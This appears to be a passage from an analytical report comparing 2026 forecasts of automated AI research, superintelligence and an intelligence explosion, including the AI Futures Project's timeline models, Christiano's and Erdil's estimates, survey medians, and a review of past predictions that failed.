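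Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI will never be far better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They argued that trained people with simple tools are already close to the best possible performance at some tasks, including these two. A machine that was clearly much better at both would be strong evidence against their argument.

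Lopsided progress is compatible with an explosion in AI research itself. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with the AI Futures Project about how long the lopsidedness would last. Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the project think that AI able to do research could be followed within months by AI able to do all white-collar work. Narayanan and Kapoor think this would take decades. The shorter estimate would gain support if one model improved greatly at law, video editing and laboratory planning in the same few months, without separate training for each.

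### What each forecast is a forecast of

The most specific recent forecasts are in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which the AI Futures Project published on 10 November. All its forecasters think a SAR will probably arrive in 2027. They give a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) will arrive before 2028. TED-AI would be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work. In August, the most bullish forecaster, Kokotajlo, gave only a 50% chance of a SAR before 2029. METR's assessment of Anthropic was the largest single reason for the change.

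Six days later, Christiano told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that there was perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down. Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center and had recently joined OpenAI's board, but said he was speaking as a private citizen. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* remarks that the world Christiano describes is very close to the one he might have described in 2016, apart from the timing.

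However, world output is nowhere near doubling in four years. If superintelligence arrived in 2027 and the economy then doubled within a year, takeoff would count as fast by his 2018 definition. It could still count as slow if superintelligence took several years to affect output much.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more sceptical. In his conversation with Kokotajlo, he gave a 10–20% chance that software improvements alone would set off an explosion in the next three years. The loop would have to continue through many orders of magnitude of improvement on a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data, and he thinks the evidence is too weak to be confident that it would. He doesn't base his estimate on AI being unlike people. His median date for full automation is 2040, although he expects AI to be able to beat any game on Steam, a large online game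 shop, by the end of 2027.

Broader surveys give later dates. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when AI would be better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The experts' median date was 2050, assuming it happens before 2100. In July, the median forecast on the site Metaculus was August 2028 for a "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for a "general" one. The "general" AI must also be able to assemble a model car with a robot, among other things.

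| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | A company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Christiano | Superintelligence | About 1 in 3 by November 2027 |
| Kokotajlo | Extreme superintelligence | Over 50% before 2029 |
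| Erdil | Extreme superintelligence | 10–20% before late 2029 |
| Metaculus | AI that passes a set of tests of language, reasoning and game-playing | Median August 2028 |
| Metaculus | AI that passes harder tests, including one with a robot | Median October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AI that beats a strong professional in every mainly non-physical job | Median 2050, if before 2100 |

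Much of the spread comes from the middle column. An event that requires every ability can't happen before the last one arrives. Suppose AI passes the best people at coding in 2027, at running experiments in 2028, at choosing them in 2029 and at editing films in 2036. A forecaster whose definition requires only the first three will say 2029, and one whose definition requires all four will say 2036, even though they agree on when each ability will arrive. The institute's definition is demanding, so missing abilities delay its date the most. Its forecast is also the least up to date, because the survey came before METR's assessment, and the institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its experts are underestimating progress.

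The forecasts also rest on different assumptions about what people will do. Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, and Christiano bases his figure on nobody slowing down at all. Pachocki expects voluntary slowdowns to become common, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI top scientist urges ‘extreme caution’ with pace of AI*. Smith doubts that a partial slowdown would change much. He writes that halving the pace would delay an explosion from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037.

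### Where the missing abilities enter the calculation

The AI Futures Project publishes enough of its method to show how it treats what AI can't yet do. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, forecast an earlier milestone, the Automated Coder. This is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. Their simplest model has three inputs. These are the speed-up u that AI gives programmers today, the time d in which the excess of that speed-up over 1 doubles, and the speed-up U that corresponds to an Automated Coder. The waiting time is then

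d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Kokotajlo's median values were a speed-up of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and a speed-up of 20 at the milestone. These give 5 × log₂ 19 ≈ 21 months, or May 2028. The other rows of the table change one value at a time.

| Assumption | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's median values | May 2028 |
| AI speeds up programmers only 1.2 times today | May 2029 |
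| The excess doubles every ten months | Early 2030 |
| The milestone needs a speed-up of 100 | May 2029 |
| The milestone needs a speed-up of 1,000 | October 2030 |

The last row shows that if AI had to be fifty times as helpful as Kokotajlo assumes, it would arrive less than two and a half years later. Exponential growth makes almost any missing ability look like a short delay. But the formula can't represent an ability that doesn't improve. If people still had to do a tenth of the work, Amdahl's law would cap the speed-up at 10, so it would never reach 20, whatever the doubling time. The date therefore depends less on the three numbers than on the assumption that AI will keep taking over the work people still do.

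A SAR also needs research judgement, which agents have been worst at. The November update extends the recent trend in AI's research judgement along a straight line and forecasts a SAR in July or September 2027, depending on how it treats uncertainty in the inputs.

The group's full model gives an even earlier median date for the arrival of a SAR, February 2027. The model simulates many possible futures, each with different values for the unknown quantities. Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulations in which AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7 in November 2026, which is how they interpret METR's findings. In the typical remaining simulation, AI already had the judgement of a median human researcher in September.

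That starting point is open to doubt, because the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study chose their experiments so badly. To see how much the starting point matters, suppose the best researchers' judgement is three units above the median researcher's, and AI's judgement improves by three units a year. If AI starts at the median in September 2026, it catches up with the best researchers in September 2027. If it starts three units below the median, it catches up in 2028, or in 2030 if it also improves half as fast.

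The new forecast also depends heavily on the figure of 1.7. In the August version of the model, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance, even in Kokotajlo's simulations. The new forecast therefore relies on simulations that were unlikely under the old one. If something the model leaves out, such as a one-off gain from a new training method, caused Anthropic's speed-up, those simulations match the data for the wrong reason. With METR's estimate from all developers' scores, AI's contribution would be about 1.3, which is much less surprising. When Lifland and colleagues added a second condition, a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the predicted dates moved later.

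They checked the result against several simpler methods:

- extending employees' own estimates of how much AI helps them gives a SAR in mid-2028;
- extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated gives late 2027;
- extending the growing benefit of each extra point on the capability index gives July or December 2027.

The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because they rely heavily on data from one company, Anthropic, and some of that data comes from the same staff surveys. If Anthropic's recent pace is unusual, the methods will all be wrong.

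### What researchers said in interviews

AI researchers often name the missing abilities as the main uncertainty. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Fifteen distinguished between carrying out research and having good ideas for it, and often expected the ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought producing ideas would be easy but telling good ones from bad would be hard. A PhD student explained the difficulty by saying that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are enormously valuable, while models tend to learn what is typical of their data.

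Only two of the 25 researchers clearly rejected the possibility of recursive self-improvement. But technical doubts about explosive growth came up in sixteen interviews, and computing power came up as a limit in eleven. Many of these researchers seem to think AI could improve itself recursively but doubt that this would cause an explosion. The definition that Field and colleagues gave them also didn't require very fast growth. It described exponential growth that eventually needs no human intervention, and exponential growth can be steady.

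Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research. Academics more often saw major obstacles, though one professor said he saw none to automating the work of a PhD student. Company researchers said they had watched one objection after another turn out to be false. Academics said that companies have a reason to exaggerate because they depend on investors, and one admitted that people in universities risk looking like cranks if they raise the subject.

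We can't infer from these numbers what AI researchers in general believe. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and interviewed 25, ten of whom they found through personal contacts and recommendations. All the interviews took place before the speed-up that METR measured. They are better evidence of why people disagree than of how many disagree.

### Claims that events overtook and dates that slipped

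Sceptics of language models have a poor record of predicting what these systems would never do. In January 2022, LeCun said in an interview that a model trained on text, even a "GPT-5000", would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Chatbots were getting this right about a year later. Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022, a year before OpenAI released GPT-4. He was right that models would go on inventing facts, but wrong to see that as a sign that progress was stalling.

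A more recent example is *Humanity in the Age of AI*, published on 30 November 2025, in which El Louadi wrote that current models "remain narrow" and that nothing in the data pointed to acceleration. METR later estimated that Anthropic's rate of progress had begun to double the month before publication.

One of his comparisons shows how such a mistake can happen. He pointed out that yearly spending on AI research had grown from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, had shrunk from 16.1 points to 3.6. The gains had to shrink once the best models scored around 90%, however fast the models were improving, because scores can't exceed 100%.

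El Louadi also wrote that no system had ever shown sustained, open-ended self-improvement without people, and that is still true a year later. AI now does much of the work of building AI, but no one has publicly demonstrated a system that does all of it.

People who forecast an explosion have been wrong about dates for much longer. Good's date passed with the end of the twentieth century, while Vinge's range runs until 2030. In 2025, Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. He later said this had come true at Anthropic, though not yet everywhere.

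The dates in *AI 2027* have been the most closely watched. The title refers to the single year that Kokotajlo and colleagues thought most likely, though they later added a note that their median dates were somewhat later. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained at the time that Kokotajlo's own median had moved from 2027 to 2028 during the writing. In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had, partly because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before coding was fully automated. Kokotajlo gave a rough date of 2030, which news reports described as a postponement of the apocalypse. In August 2026 the group judged that events were moving 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. In November it calculated that AI's contribution to the pace was five months ahead of the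 scenario.

The December revision now looks too cautious, since it lowered the estimate of the early speed-up that METR later found. But a forecast that moves back several years and then forward again within twelve months can't be very precise. The forecasters' August ranges gave a better idea of what they knew. Eli Lifland's range for the arrival of the Automated Coder ran from June 2027 to October 2070, with a one in ten chance that it would arrive later.
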